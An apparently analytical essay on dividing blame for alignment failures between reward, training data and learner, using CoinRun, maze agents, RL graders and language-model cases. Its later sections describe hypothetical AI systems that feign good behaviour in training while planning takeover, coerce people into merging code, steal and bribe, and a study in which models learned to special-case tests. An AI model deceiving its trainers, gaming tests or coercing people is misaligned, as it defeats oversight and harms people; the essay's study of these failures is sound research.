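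Learning what causes the *reward* is a separate problem that requires varied data. Langosco and colleagues suggest that methods for finding patterns that hold across diverse training environments might help an agent identify the true cause of its reward. The default CoinRun levels lack that diversity.

Wentworth also wrote in his reply that the *architecture* must be robust, so his standard now covers the network's design as well as the reward and the training distribution. This makes the standard easier to meet, since a network that cannot detect the added digit cannot act on it. But it also strengthens the third complaint, because "outer alignment failure" now includes faults in the learner.

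### Wentworth's amended formula

The original standard counts very different faults as outer alignment failures. The boat race has a faulty reward, and the default CoinRun levels are too uniform. The CoinRun agent that could no longer play after the image contrast changed had simply become incompetent. Each case counts because some policy is optimal in training and does badly in deployment.

Ngo argued that this was not how people used the terms. He quoted Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Vlad Mikulik, who had all said that a model can perform well in training and still be inner misaligned. Wentworth answered that the three had not noticed what their own definitions implied.

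Ngo proposed a three-way division instead. Bad behaviour is an outer alignment problem if the training reward function, or a natural generalisation of it, would reward it highly. It is an inner alignment problem if the agent is a mesa-optimizer and chose the behaviour to further its own goals. Otherwise it is a robustness problem.

Wentworth tried to apply his original argument to these definitions. He wrote that either the training reward function rewarded the bad behaviour highly, so outer alignment failed, or it did not, so training failed to optimize. CoinRun fits neither case, because the reward function gives nothing for running past a moved coin to an empty wall, yet an agent that does so may have earned the highest possible score in training. The argument leaves out a third possibility, that behaviour that is optimal in training stops being optimal in deployment.

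Wentworth soon supplied one. He agreed to split his idea of outer alignment into a part about the reward and a part about robustness, and in an update to the post he restated his main claim:

$$\text{outer alignment} + \text{no generalization error} + \text{full optimization} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{alignment}$$

Written with the average scores J from earlier sections, the claim becomes a chain:

$$\pi \;\in\; \arg\max J_{\text{train}} \;\subseteq\; \arg\max J_{\text{deploy}} \;\subseteq\; \{\text{aligned policies}\}$$

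Full optimization means that the trained policy π is among the best in training. If there is no generalization error, every policy that is best in training is also best in deployment. If the reward is outer aligned, every policy that is best in deployment does what the designers want. When all three hold, π must be aligned.

In the comments, Wentworth described the last condition as a reward function that gives good policies high reward in deployment. The boat race meets that description because sailing laps earns top reward, but a useless policy earns just as much. The formula therefore requires that high-scoring policies be good, as Hubinger's definition does.

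| Case | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| Boat race | Outer alignment |
| CoinRun trained on default levels | No generalization error |
| Maze in which the cheese is occasionally away from the corner, but the agent still goes to the corner | Full optimization |

No experiment could refute the formula, since it is true by logic. It is useful because engineers can check the three conditions separately. The conditions are sufficient for alignment but not necessary. An agent trained on the default CoinRun levels might happen to learn to seek the coin, and it would then be aligned even though the levels did not ensure it.

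The amendment largely answers the complaint about vagueness, but it makes CoinRun a generalization error, so Wentworth can no longer call it an outer alignment failure. A supporter of the broader definition can still use "misspecification" for a failure of either the reward condition or the generalization condition, but has to say which one failed.

"Generalization error" is a broad category that includes both the agent that runs past the coin and the one that fails when the contrast changes. Hubinger's scheme divides it into failures of capability and failures of objective. Ngo had a similar worry about a looser definition of inner alignment that Hubinger offered in the same discussion. If inner alignment means that the trained model behaves well according to the training objective, Ngo wrote, every capability problem becomes an inner alignment problem. Under that definition, moving generalization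 failures from "outer" to "inner" alignment would make "inner alignment" the vague term instead.

### Agents that kept a proxy goal although training penalized it

Experiments cannot refute a definition, so the circularity complaint is more exactly that the broader definition counts every deployment failure as misspecification. If it does, a person who uses it could never be wrong to call a deployment failure misspecification.

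The maze experiments provide some examples. Cheese in the Corner, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, found that ordinary training produced agents that went to the empty corner even when one training level in a hundred had the cheese elsewhere. An agent that looked for the cheese would have scored higher on the training objective, so by Wentworth's original argument, the training algorithm failed to find a better policy. The same applies to the maze agents of Langosco and colleagues that still preferred the corner when the cheese's position varied in training. Their Keys and Chests agent is a weaker example, because chests were so plentiful in its training levels that hoarding keys barely reduced its reward.

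These classifications also lead to different predictions. If the algorithm is at fault, more training on the same levels should help, as it sometimes did in Cheese on a Dish. More training on the default CoinRun levels should not help.

A defender of the broader definition can still discard this content, though, by using a point Ngo added in parentheses. If a problem did appear in training and the optimizer failed to remove it, he wrote, then it evidently made up too small a share of the data. That would be a fault in the training distribution, so it too could count as outer misalignment. Any failure could then be blamed on distinguishing levels being either missing from training or too rare, and no result could count against the learning algorithm.

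Wentworth's post allows this move. His equations consider only the policies that are exactly optimal in training, but his prose requires all systems that "perform well" in training to perform well in deployment too. An agent that earns no reward in one per cent of training levels and plays the others perfectly still earns about 99 per cent of the available reward, and most people would say that it performs well. If it then fails in deployment, the algorithm is at fault under the equations, but the objective is at fault under the prose.

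The classification depends on ε, which in the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is how far below the best score a policy can fall and still count as performing well. Suppose an agent always goes to the corner, earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, and otherwise plays perfectly. The table shows how its failure is classified under three ways of choosing ε.

| Share of levels with the cheese elsewhere | ε = 0 | ε = 2%, fixed in advance | ε chosen after the failure |
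|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training levels | Training levels | Training levels |
| 1% | Algorithm | Training levels | Training levels |
| 5% | Algorithm | Algorithm | Training levels |

The last column is circular, since a defender can always choose an ε large enough to blame the levels. Setting ε to zero has the opposite problem, because almost every failure is then the algorithm's fault. The middle column avoids both problems, provided the two per cent was chosen for a reason unrelated to the result.

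The rarity of distinguishing levels can still be a good explanation for a failure. If it is correct, the failure should disappear when designers add more of these levels, as it did in Cheese in the Corner. But the share needed also depends on the learner, since ACCEL succeeded in the same game with far fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training needed.

### A criterion fixed before training

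The broader definition escapes the charge of circularity if designers say what would make a training distribution adequate before they see how the agent behaves. They need to state three things:

- the deployment distribution they have in mind;
- the average loss of reward they could tolerate there, written δ;
- the allowance ε for imperfect optimization, which they could estimate from earlier runs of the same algorithm on other tasks.

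A simple version of the criterion follows from the kind of training mixture that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. Let a share α of the training levels come from the deployment distribution and the rest be ordinary levels. Assume that the agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can be best in all of them. Its regret G is then a weighted average:

$$G_{\text{train}} = (1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,G_{\text{deploy}}$$

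Neither kind of regret can be negative. If training brings the total down to ε or less, the second term alone cannot exceed ε, and therefore

$$G_{\text{deploy}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

The training distribution is adequate if this bound is at most δ, which means α must be at least ε/δ. For example, if returns are scaled so that the best is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.2, then at least 5% of the training levels have to come from the deployment distribution.

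Now suppose the agent loses more than δ in deployment. If the share was below five per cent, the designers had already accepted that the training levels were inadequate. If it was above five per cent and the agent's training regret exceeded ε, training did not optimize the agent well enough. If the share was above five per cent and the training regret was within ε, the calculation rules out such a loss on the stated deployment distribution, so the actual distribution must have differed from the one the designers assumed.

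The third result is the one that would undermine a defense of the training levels, because it would show that an explicit claim was false. The pre-pandemic assistant that keeps booking restaurants would probably be such a case. Designers in 2019 would have described a deployment distribution without a pandemic, and that description would have turned out to be wrong in 2020. Whether they should be blamed is a separate question.

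The calculation assumes that designers can train on samples of the situations they expect in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar assumption, and acknowledge that other assumptions may be needed if no distinguishing level is available before deployment. They point to research on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty to ask an expert.

Friedl and colleagues' ambiguity condition is another test designers can apply before training, and it does not require any distinguishing levels. Anyone who thought of "reach the right-hand end" could have found the problem on the default CoinRun levels without training an agent. But someone has to think of the proxy, whereas the regret calculation does not require a list of proxies.

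Calling a training distribution inadequate is not a prediction that the agent will fail. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that their theorem describes when goal misgeneralization is *possible* and does not model inductive bias. In the earlier invented calculation for CoinRun, running right was still acceptable with two per cent of the coins moved, but in practice moving that share made the failure much rarer. This result does not show that the calculation was wrong, because the calculation does not predict what happens below its threshold.

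An average tolerance can also hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves perfectly in 999 levels and causes serious harm in one could easily satisfy a δ of 0.2. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post suggested requiring good behaviour on the training distribution and *non-catastrophic* behaviour in deployment, which would help here. When a single failure matters greatly, designers would have to limit the worst case as well as the average.

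### Whether the reward-only definition can be protected too

Defenders of the reward-only definition can avoid refutation in a similar way, by choosing how the reward applies to situations that never occurred in training. For any misbehaviour in a new situation, some reward function matches the original throughout training and gives that misbehaviour a low score. A defender who adopts that function after the failure can always say that the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal. A critic can just as easily choose a function that also matches the original throughout training but gives the misbehaviour a high score, and call the reward misspecified.

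Both choices can look natural, as an example from Friedl and colleagues shows. A system reads measurements from a weather station and answers questions about them. During deployment, the station's wind gauge jams at zero. Suppose the system keeps repeating that reading. If the reward compares answers with the station's report, "no wind" earns full reward, and the fault lies in the reward, which measures the wrong thing. If the reward compares answers with a second station, the same answer scores badly whenever the wind is blowing, and the system seems to have learned to repeat the report instead of describing the weather. The two rewards would have been identical as long as both stations worked and gave the same readings.

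The designers' code settles this case, because it reads from one station or the other. The code settles CoinRun too. The classification is more open to choice when people provide the reward, because they may not have decided how they would judge a situation they have never seen. *Pop quiz* finds that comparing the ideal, design and revealed objectives does not make clear which category a situation belongs to.

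*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* recommends a division of responsibilities, which can protect against after-the-fact excuses only if designers settle it before the failure. For the reward-only definition, they would have to say which code or judges will score new behaviour, and what information the judges will have.

Philosophers of science call this difficulty the Duhem-Quine problem. A scientific theory makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the theory or one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. Similarly, under Wentworth's amended formula, a misaligned agent shows only that at least one of the three conditions failed, so someone determined to defend one condition can blame the other two.

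Astronomers faced this problem in the nineteenth century, when Uranus did not move as they had calculated. They kept Newton's theory of gravity and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. As Friedl and colleagues recount in another context, astronomers worked out where an unseen planet should be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Astronomers later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist.

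Proposing an extra planet was reasonable in both cases because anyone with a good enough telescope could look for it. Excuses for a failed training run can also be tested. A designer who thinks the distinguishing levels were too rare can add more and train again. One who thinks the reward was correct can run the unchanged reward code on the level where the agent failed.

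## How to divide the blame between reward and data

Tests like these show which repairs work, but not how much of the CoinRun failure to blame on the reward and how much on the levels.

### How much the training rewards would have to change

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo's Framing 1.5 classifies misbehaviour by its main cause. He calls the failure outer misalignment if the main cause was incorrect training rewards, and inner misalignment if it was the agent's inductive biases.

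Rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything an agent does, so Ngo suggests measuring how much designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The rewards were at fault if correcting a few data points would have been enough, and the inductive biases were at fault if even large changes would hardly have helped.

Every reward on the default CoinRun levels was correct. Designers could not have relied on changing the rewards to prevent the failure, because an agent that perfectly pursued the coin and one that perfectly ran right would still have earned the same reward. By Ngo's measure, CoinRun is a failure of inductive bias.

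That verdict exaggerates the bias. Ngo's clear case of inner misalignment involves very strong biases towards misbehaviour, but even a faint bias can decide between two policies that earn the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues made the failure much rarer by moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels, with the same network and algorithm. The bias was probably not very strong if so little contrary evidence could overcome it. Changing the rewards was hopeless because of the training levels, which Ngo's rule does not clearly cover.

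Ngo writes about correcting data points, and CoinRun had none that needed correcting. This counts against including the levels under "training rewards", even though an agent that meets different levels receives different rewards. If the levels were included, moving 2 per cent of the coins would be a small change to the rewards, and CoinRun would be a case of outer misalignment.

Ngo acknowledges in a footnote that his measure could classify the same failure differently as reward methods change. Designers currently reward behaviour, but some researchers have proposed rewarding a network for its internal activations too. A network that looks for the coin presumably has different activations from one that runs right, even when their actions match, so such a reward might distinguish them on the default levels. The failure would then count as outer misalignment. Ngo welcomes this result because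 he thinks turning inner failures into more legible outer ones is a step towards fixing them.

He also suggested taking the measurement with techniques that trace a model's outputs back to its training data. Researchers have since developed such techniques for reinforcement learning. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the influence of a training sample z as the change in some outcome f when training runs again without it:

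$$f(\theta^{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

Here θ is the final set of network parameters, and θ⁻ᶻ is the set that training would have produced without sample z. Removing a sample affects later updates to the network and the data the agent then collects. Retraining for every sample would take too much computation, so Liu and colleagues estimate the difference between θ and θ⁻ᶻ. On two simulated robots, their estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.2 with the measured effects of removing data, where 1 would be perfect. An older method had correlations of 0.06 and 0.14.

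Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested existing estimators on a small language model with a planted habit, so that the habit's source was known. Ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, without any reference to the habit, did about as well as the methods meant to find its source. The results for individual responses changed from one random seed to the next.

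Even with better estimates, Ngo's rule would not work for CoinRun. These methods measure the effect of removing data, but the problem with the default levels is missing data. Removing any one of the 100,000 levels would still leave an agent that runs to the right, so each level would have an influence close to zero.

### Adding the levels as a third factor

A 2023 post, *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, adds the training environment to Ngo's two factors. According to the post, all three could have been improved in CoinRun. The levels changed between training and testing, the reward could have included a bonus for speed, and the algorithm could have made the coin's pixels more prominent.

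The bonus would not have separated the two goals, since both kinds of agent reach the coin equally fast on the default levels.

With three factors, Ngo's measure can be extended to each of them. Let r be the reward function, D the training levels, and A the learner, meaning the network and its training algorithm. The smallest change to the levels that would have prevented the failure is

$$c_{\text{levels}} = \min_{D'}\ \big\{\, d(D, D') \;:\; \text{Train}(r, D', A)\ \text{seeks the coin} \,\big\}$$

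where d is the size of a change. The measures for the reward and the learner have the same form, with r or A changing instead of D.

In CoinRun, no change to the reward alone would reliably have prevented the failure, but changing about 2 per cent of the levels would have made it rare. Nobody has measured how much the learner would have to change to prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues changed the learner when they built ACE, but they also trained their agent on levels with moved coins.

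On these figures, the levels look like the main cause. But changing 2 per cent of the levels and redesigning the network can't be measured in the same unit, so nobody can say which change is smaller. Ngo avoids this problem by measuring changes to only one factor, although he still has to decide how large a change is too large.

Three factors may not be enough either, because some of Brown and Young's agents developed different preferences when only the order of their training stages changed.

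### When two changes would each have been enough

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened *but for* an act. If the coin had not always been at the end of the level, the CoinRun agent would probably have learned to look for it. A learner for which coins were easier to learn than directions might have produced the same result even on the default levels. Both the levels and the learner are therefore causes under this test.

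The evidence for blaming the learner is weaker. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained maze agents that differed only in their random seed and ended up with different preferences, so in some games a change to the learner alone can change what the agent prefers. In CoinRun, every seed produced an agent that ran right, so preventing the failure would have taken a larger change than a new seed.

The test is more useful when limited to changes that would have produced an agent that seeks the coin. Under that limit, the reward does not count as a cause. Taken literally, the test would make the reward a cause too, because an agent with no reward would not have learned to run right.

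A graded version of the test gives the levels and the learner equal responsibility. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, argue that each winning voter is less responsible for an 11–0 election result than for a 6–5 one. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause would change the outcome. At 6–5, every winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so the degree is 1/6. If changing either the levels or the learner would have prevented the CoinRun failure, each has a degree of 1. These degrees are not shares of a total, so they can add up to more than 1.

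People often single out one cause anyway, and their choice depends partly on what they consider normal. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a definition of causality that takes this into account. The role of normality helps to explain why Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on inductive biases. They point out that almost every real-world problem needs a varied training environment and that complex environments are full of proxies, which leaves inductive biases to make the difference. An engineer who uses PPO for every project would more naturally take the learner for granted and name the levels as the cause.

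Rohin Shah has a more general objection to Ngo's rule. In *Pop quiz*, he says that looking for the main cause is better than other ways of sorting failures but hard to make precise, because there is often no single root cause. The physician Richard Cook goes further in *How Complex Systems Fail*, calling it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, because an accident requires several faults.

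### Dividing a failure with Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is a standard way to divide a joint result among several contributors. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use it to explain why a model performs worse in a new environment. The contributors are parts of the process that generates the data, such as the distribution of patients' ages. For any set S of these parts, Val(S) is the change in the model's performance if only the parts in S shift. The share of a part d is

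$$\text{Attr}(d) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{S \subseteq C\setminus\{d\}} \binom{|C|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(\text{Val}(S\cup\{d\}) - \text{Val}(S)\big)$$

where C is the set of all the parts. This is the difference d makes when it shifts, averaged over every order in which the parts could shift. The shares add up to the total change in performance, and a part that did not shift gets zero.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at hospitals in the Midwestern United States and evaluated it on Southern ones. They deliberately left some older patients out of the training data, and the method attributed 29.5 per cent of the increase in error to the shift in age. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the same idea to medical images, for example to separate the effects of a new annotation protocol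 and a different scanner.

The method would not work on CoinRun as it stands. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that it requires a known causal graph and labelled data from both environments. It also estimates performance by giving some training examples more weight, so whatever happens in the new environment must have happened at least occasionally in the old one. No default level has a coin in the middle, so there are no such examples to weight. Zhang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

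Experimenters could generate the missing levels, but they would learn nothing new. Only the coin's position changed between training and testing, so it would receive all of the blame, and the reward function and the learner would receive none. The method explains why a finished model does worse in one environment than another, whereas the dispute over CoinRun is about how training produced that model. The method could be useful if an agent failed after several changes at once, such as a moved coin and a different image contrast.

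Shapley's formula could also divide the blame among the design choices. Suppose that changing the levels alone, or the learner alone, would have prevented the whole failure. Whichever is changed first gets all the credit for preventing it, so averaging over the two orders gives the levels and the learner half the blame each. The reward gets none, because changing it would not have helped.

The shares depend on how one counts the choices, so this does not settle the question. If the levels involve two separate choices, and changing either one or the reward would have prevented the failure, there are three sufficient changes and each gets a third of the blame. The levels then get two-thirds, although the agent and its training are the same.

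*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) assigns a clinician 73.5 per cent of the blame. It divides the effect of an action between the agents' behaviour and the environment, so it too starts after training has finished.

### Cause, remedy and duty

Blame is hard to divide partly because assigning it can mean asking what caused the failure, what would be easiest to change, or who should have foreseen it. These questions can have different answers, as three cases from the debate show.

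| | CoinRun agent sent to find moved coins | Maze agent rewarded for "red things" | Assistant trained before the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Fixed coin and the learner's bias | Exits that were always red and the learner's bias | No pandemic in training and the learner's bias |
| Cheapest remedy | Move some coins | Correct the reward and add blue exits | Perhaps have it ask when circumstances change |
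| Who should have foreseen it | Whoever chose the default levels for this purpose | Whoever wrote the reward | Probably nobody |

Rewarding exits would have produced the same maze agent, so the wrong reward did not cause the failure by itself. The reward still needs correcting, and its designer could have guessed that some exits would not be red.

How much a cause contributes to a model's error can differ from how much addressing that cause helps. In the intensive-care model, the shift in age accounted for 29.5 per cent of the extra error, but collecting more data on older patients and retraining reduced the drop in performance by 36.6 per cent.

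In CoinRun, the levels are the easiest thing to change, because the designers only have to alter the code that places the coin. In some tasks, nobody can produce the situations missing from training, and it may be easier to change the learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention one attempt, in which Starace (2023) gave agents descriptions of their task in ordinary language to bias them towards the right goal.

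Duty depends on what people knew and what they were trying to do. Cobbe and colleagues described the goal of CoinRun as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level". The fixed coin did no harm in their benchmark. Because they stated its position, an engineer who later used those levels to train an agent to find coins anywhere in a level could have foreseen the problem.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person would expect to have, given what they know. As an invented example, suppose the agent would certainly fail if the coins were moved. A benchmark designer who sees a 5 per cent chance that somebody will use the agent where coins move has a degree of blame of 0.05. An engineer who knows the coins will move, but thinks the agent has an even chance of coping, has a degree of 0.5. An engineer who never thought about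 the coins would have a degree of zero, which seems too lenient. When judging a duty, it is better to use what a careful engineer would have known.

In a 2024 post on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment, Chris Leong recommended a division of responsibilities that is also based on what each part is supposed to do. For CoinRun, designers might decide that the reward function must give a reward of 10 for a coin wherever it lies, and that the training process must produce an agent that goes to the coin. The training process would then clearly be at fault for the failure.

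But "the training process" covers both the levels and the learner, so Leong's division must separate the two to show which was at fault. Each part should also be responsible only for what it can do. Leong would have the reward for a generally intelligent system penalize kidnapping, but if no kidnapping comes up in training, the penalty has no effect on the agent, however carefully the designers wrote it. Someone must therefore also be responsible for ensuring that the penalty affects the agent.

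### Shah's case against sorting failures

Shah thinks it is a mistake to sort failures into outer and inner misalignment at all. He considers two methods besides Ngo's search for the main cause.

One way to divide the blame is to compare the designers' objective with the agent's. This comparison depends on rewards for situations that never arose in training. Shah objects that these rewards are often unclear, and a commenter on his post adds that they had no influence on the trained model.

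The other method classifies a failure using only the feedback the agent received. If some of it was bad, the failure is outer misalignment. If it was all good but the agent generalized poorly, the failure is inner misalignment. Shah likes that this suggests a fix, either better feedback or more varied data. But the classification depends on what counts as good feedback. If it means rewarding good results, CoinRun's feedback was good and the failure is inner. If it means rewarding good results only when they were achieved for the right reasons, the agent should not have received 10 points for a coin it happened to touch on the way to the wall, and the failure is outer. In practice, training often includes a little bad feedback, and Shah sees no principled way to say how much would make a failure outer.

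He prefers to treat outer and inner alignment as steps in a plan. Paul Christiano uses the terms similarly in an interview that Alex Turner quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Christiano doesn't think one can generally identify an outer part and an inner part in a system, and he mostly uses the words to describe one particular strategy.

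In Shah's version of the plan, designers first decide what counts as good feedback and then build a process that provides it. They then search for new situations in which the agent would behave badly, and fix the behavior by adding those situations to training or changing the network's design. In CoinRun, the second step was already done, because the reward code gave good feedback. In the search, the designers would have found a level with a moved coin, and they could have added more like it to training. They would not have needed to decide whether the levels or the learner was to blame, since the plan allows them to change either.

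A commenter on *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* defends the use of plans in a similar way. The commenter argues that a useful division of the alignment problem is one where solving every part would solve the whole, and that a list of root causes doesn't provide this. John Wentworth's amended formula does provide it and, unlike Shah's plan, also lets us sort failures by which of its three conditions did not hold.

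Shah still considers CoinRun a clear case of goal misgeneralization, because its objective is a program and people agree on what that program would do in new levels. For less clear cases, he recommends discussing feedback quality and the data distribution instead of trying to classify them.

Designers who follow Shah would still have most of what they need to make repairs. If a maze agent walks past a blue exit, they can check the feedback in that maze to see whether the reward is wrong, without having to name the failure. But they would lose a simple way to compare failures across projects, such as counting whether bad rewards or narrow training data cause more of them. They would also still need another way to judge whether they had done their duty, because Shah's steps don't specify how long to search for bad situations. After any failure, a critic can say that they should have searched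 longer.

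## Reward and data in the training of language models

Shah could call CoinRun a clear case because its reward function is a short program that anyone can run on a level where the coin has been moved. Developers of language models seldom have a reward function this simple. They train a model to predict large amounts of text, then adjust it with examples and with reinforcement learning, where the rewards come from human judgements, software tests or other models.

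The CoinRun vocabulary has carried over anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, separates goal misspecification from goal misgeneralisation and still uses the moved coin to illustrate misgeneralisation. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct but no better at finding correct answers. The box that defines the two terms gives no language-model example of misgeneralisation.

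### Tasks that bring their own graders

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, asked 18 people at AI companies and specialist startups how they build RL environments for language models. In this industry, an environment is the set of actions a model can take together with whatever determines their effects, such as a file system or a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is a prompt that states the goal, plus a *grader* that scores the attempt. In a typical coding task, the environment holds a program with a known bug, and the grader runs tests to check whether the model fixed it. Vendors often build and sell environments and tasks together, and people use the words loosely.

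CoinRun had one reward function for all its levels, whereas a coding model may meet a different grader in every task. If task i has the prompt x_i and the grader g_i, and D is the distribution of tasks, training raises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\,g_i(y)\,\big]$$

where y is the model's attempt. The designers of CoinRun could have changed the levels and left the reward alone. Here every new task needs a grader, so a developer who broadens the data also writes more of the reward and may get it wrong.

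Within a single task, reward and data can still be separated. A developer can keep the prompt fixed, read the grader and check whether it would pass a bad answer. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried about this most. One mentioned that a model might find a bug's fix in later versions of the program, if the environment's builder had carelessly left them in the files. A copied fix would earn full reward in training, which makes this misspecification under either definition. But the developer could repair it by deleting the later versions, which changes the environment, or by having the grader check how the model got its answer, which changes the reward.

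Graders also affect which tasks stay in training. Some common algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, and they learn nothing if every attempt gets the same score. Several interviewees therefore wanted the model to pass at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and developers might drop a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent. A grader that wrongly rewards a shortcut raises the pass rate, so developers could drop a task from the training data even though the model has never properly solved it.

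IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments that Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference. They conclude that flaws in the environment can cause misalignment even when the reward function is designed correctly, because models exploit hidden correlations and other loopholes. Langosco and colleagues' scoring test would distinguish between these flaws, because a hidden correlation, such as the coin's fixed position, can leave every training score correct, while a loophole that earns reward makes some scores wrong.

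### InstructGPT's advice on theft

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a failure in a language model. The researchers gave Gopher, a large DeepMind model, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 and asks the user for the unknown values. Each example had exactly two unknowns. When an expression had none, as in 6 + 2, Gopher tended to ask a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. This case is easy to diagnose because anyone can read the ten examples and see that they are correct and that none of them lacks unknowns.

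InstructGPT is harder to diagnose. OpenAI trained it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. *Goal Misgeneralization* lists this only as a "possible example" because the behavior has two plausible explanations.

The researchers suspect that InstructGPT's training contained few harmful questions. On innocent questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same behaviour, so the model could have learned either. If so, the failure resembles the one in CoinRun. However, during training OpenAI told its labellers, who compared the model's answers, to put helpfulness before truthfulness and harmlessness. They might have preferred the advice on theft to a refusal, in which case the feedback was wrong.

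One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the rewards for such answers were noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others rejecting it. Shah and his co-authors could not tell whether this was goal misgeneralization.

A small calculation shows why noise makes the case so hard to classify. Developers commonly fit a reward model to comparisons by assuming that

$$r(\text{advice}) - r(\text{refusal}) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

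where q is the probability that a labeller prefers the advice. If q is 0.6, the advice gets about 0.41 more reward than the refusal. If q is 0.4, it gets 0.41 less. So a modest change in the labellers' opinions turns a case of misspecification into a possible case of goal misgeneralization.

Rarity can also make the reward wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.4 but the training data contain only ten independent comparisons of this kind. There is about a 17 per cent chance that six or more of them favour the advice, and a reward model fitted to those ten alone would then score the advice above the alternative. A real reward model would also learn from comparisons on other subjects. Still, a shortage of data can make a learned reward incorrect, so both explanations of InstructGPT's answer could be true.

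The distinction still affects how OpenAI would fix the problem. If harmful questions were just rare, OpenAI could add more of them. But if labellers were rewarding harmful answers, OpenAI would have to change the labellers' instructions first, because more questions under the same instructions would teach the model to give more of those answers. Similarly, adding blue exits would not help a designer who rewards "red things".

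### What people would have rewarded

Labellers can be asked about a theft question, but asking them may not help with a failure used in Shah's survey of alignment researchers. In his first scenario, a company trains an AI system to write *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program. Human programmers review each request and merge it into the program if it is useful, and the system gets a reward for each merged request. The programmers never make a mistake during training. After deployment, the system builds "human farms" where it forces people to spend all day merging requests that add useless print statements.

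The second scenario adds that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful requests to win the programmers' trust, while already planning to take over. This detail changed many of the researchers' verdicts.

*Goal Misgeneralization* tells a similar story about a system whose goal is to have people click the "merge" button. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write good code. Later the system steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. The paper presents this as a case of goal misgeneralization, but that depends on what reward the useless requests would have received:

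| Reward for a useless request after deployment | Likely score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person clicks "merge" | High | Misspecification |
| Whether the original programmers, free to refuse, would find it useful | Low | Goal misgeneralization |
| What a reward model trained on the programmers' choices computes | Unknown until someone runs it | Depends on the score |

In Shah's first scenario, the click always matched the programmers' opinion during training, so nobody can tell from the training record which one was the reward. The company might know. If its code rewarded every merge, the reward function was the click, and forced clicks count. If it asked programmers to rate the code, their opinion counts, but somebody must still decide which programmers to ask and whether to tell them about the farms.

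A reward model is a program that can score any pull request, but it may not make the reward as clear as it is in CoinRun. Its score for something unlike its training data may be as arbitrary as the lava readings from Alice's perception system. If it is given only the code, it could also give a low score to a useless print statement and a high score to a useful change that a prisoner was forced to approve, even though the system's conduct is equally bad in both cases.

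Supporters of the broader definition can call the specification inadequate without settling any of this, because training included no situation in which the system could coerce a reviewer. They would still need to know what the reward was before adding such situations, since the system would learn to coerce people if it were rewarded for clicks.

### Correct labels and the wrong reasoning

The programmers in Shah's scenarios judged every pull request correctly. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found that even perfect judgements can leave a model more inclined to cheat. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with some test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to *special-case* its program, for example by making it return the incorrect answer for that test's input. The researchers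 counted any such program as a hack.

They first instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for them, and it produced hacks 28 per cent of the time. They then drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks, using another language model as a judge and checking by hand. This left 146 honest answers. They trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate those answers, but deleted the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

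On new problems from the same source, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. Hacking fell when the researchers trained on honest answers and kept the instruction in the data.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. The model mentioned the test cases in its reasoning for half of the honest answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and identified a test as wrong in 20 per cent. In one answer, it noticed that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered a workaround, and then wrote a correct program. That answer was correctly labelled honest, but training on it also taught the model to consider workarounds.

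If p is the share of problems on which the model considers gaming the tests, its overall hack rate is

$$P(\text{hack}) = p\,h_1 + (1-p)\,h_0$$

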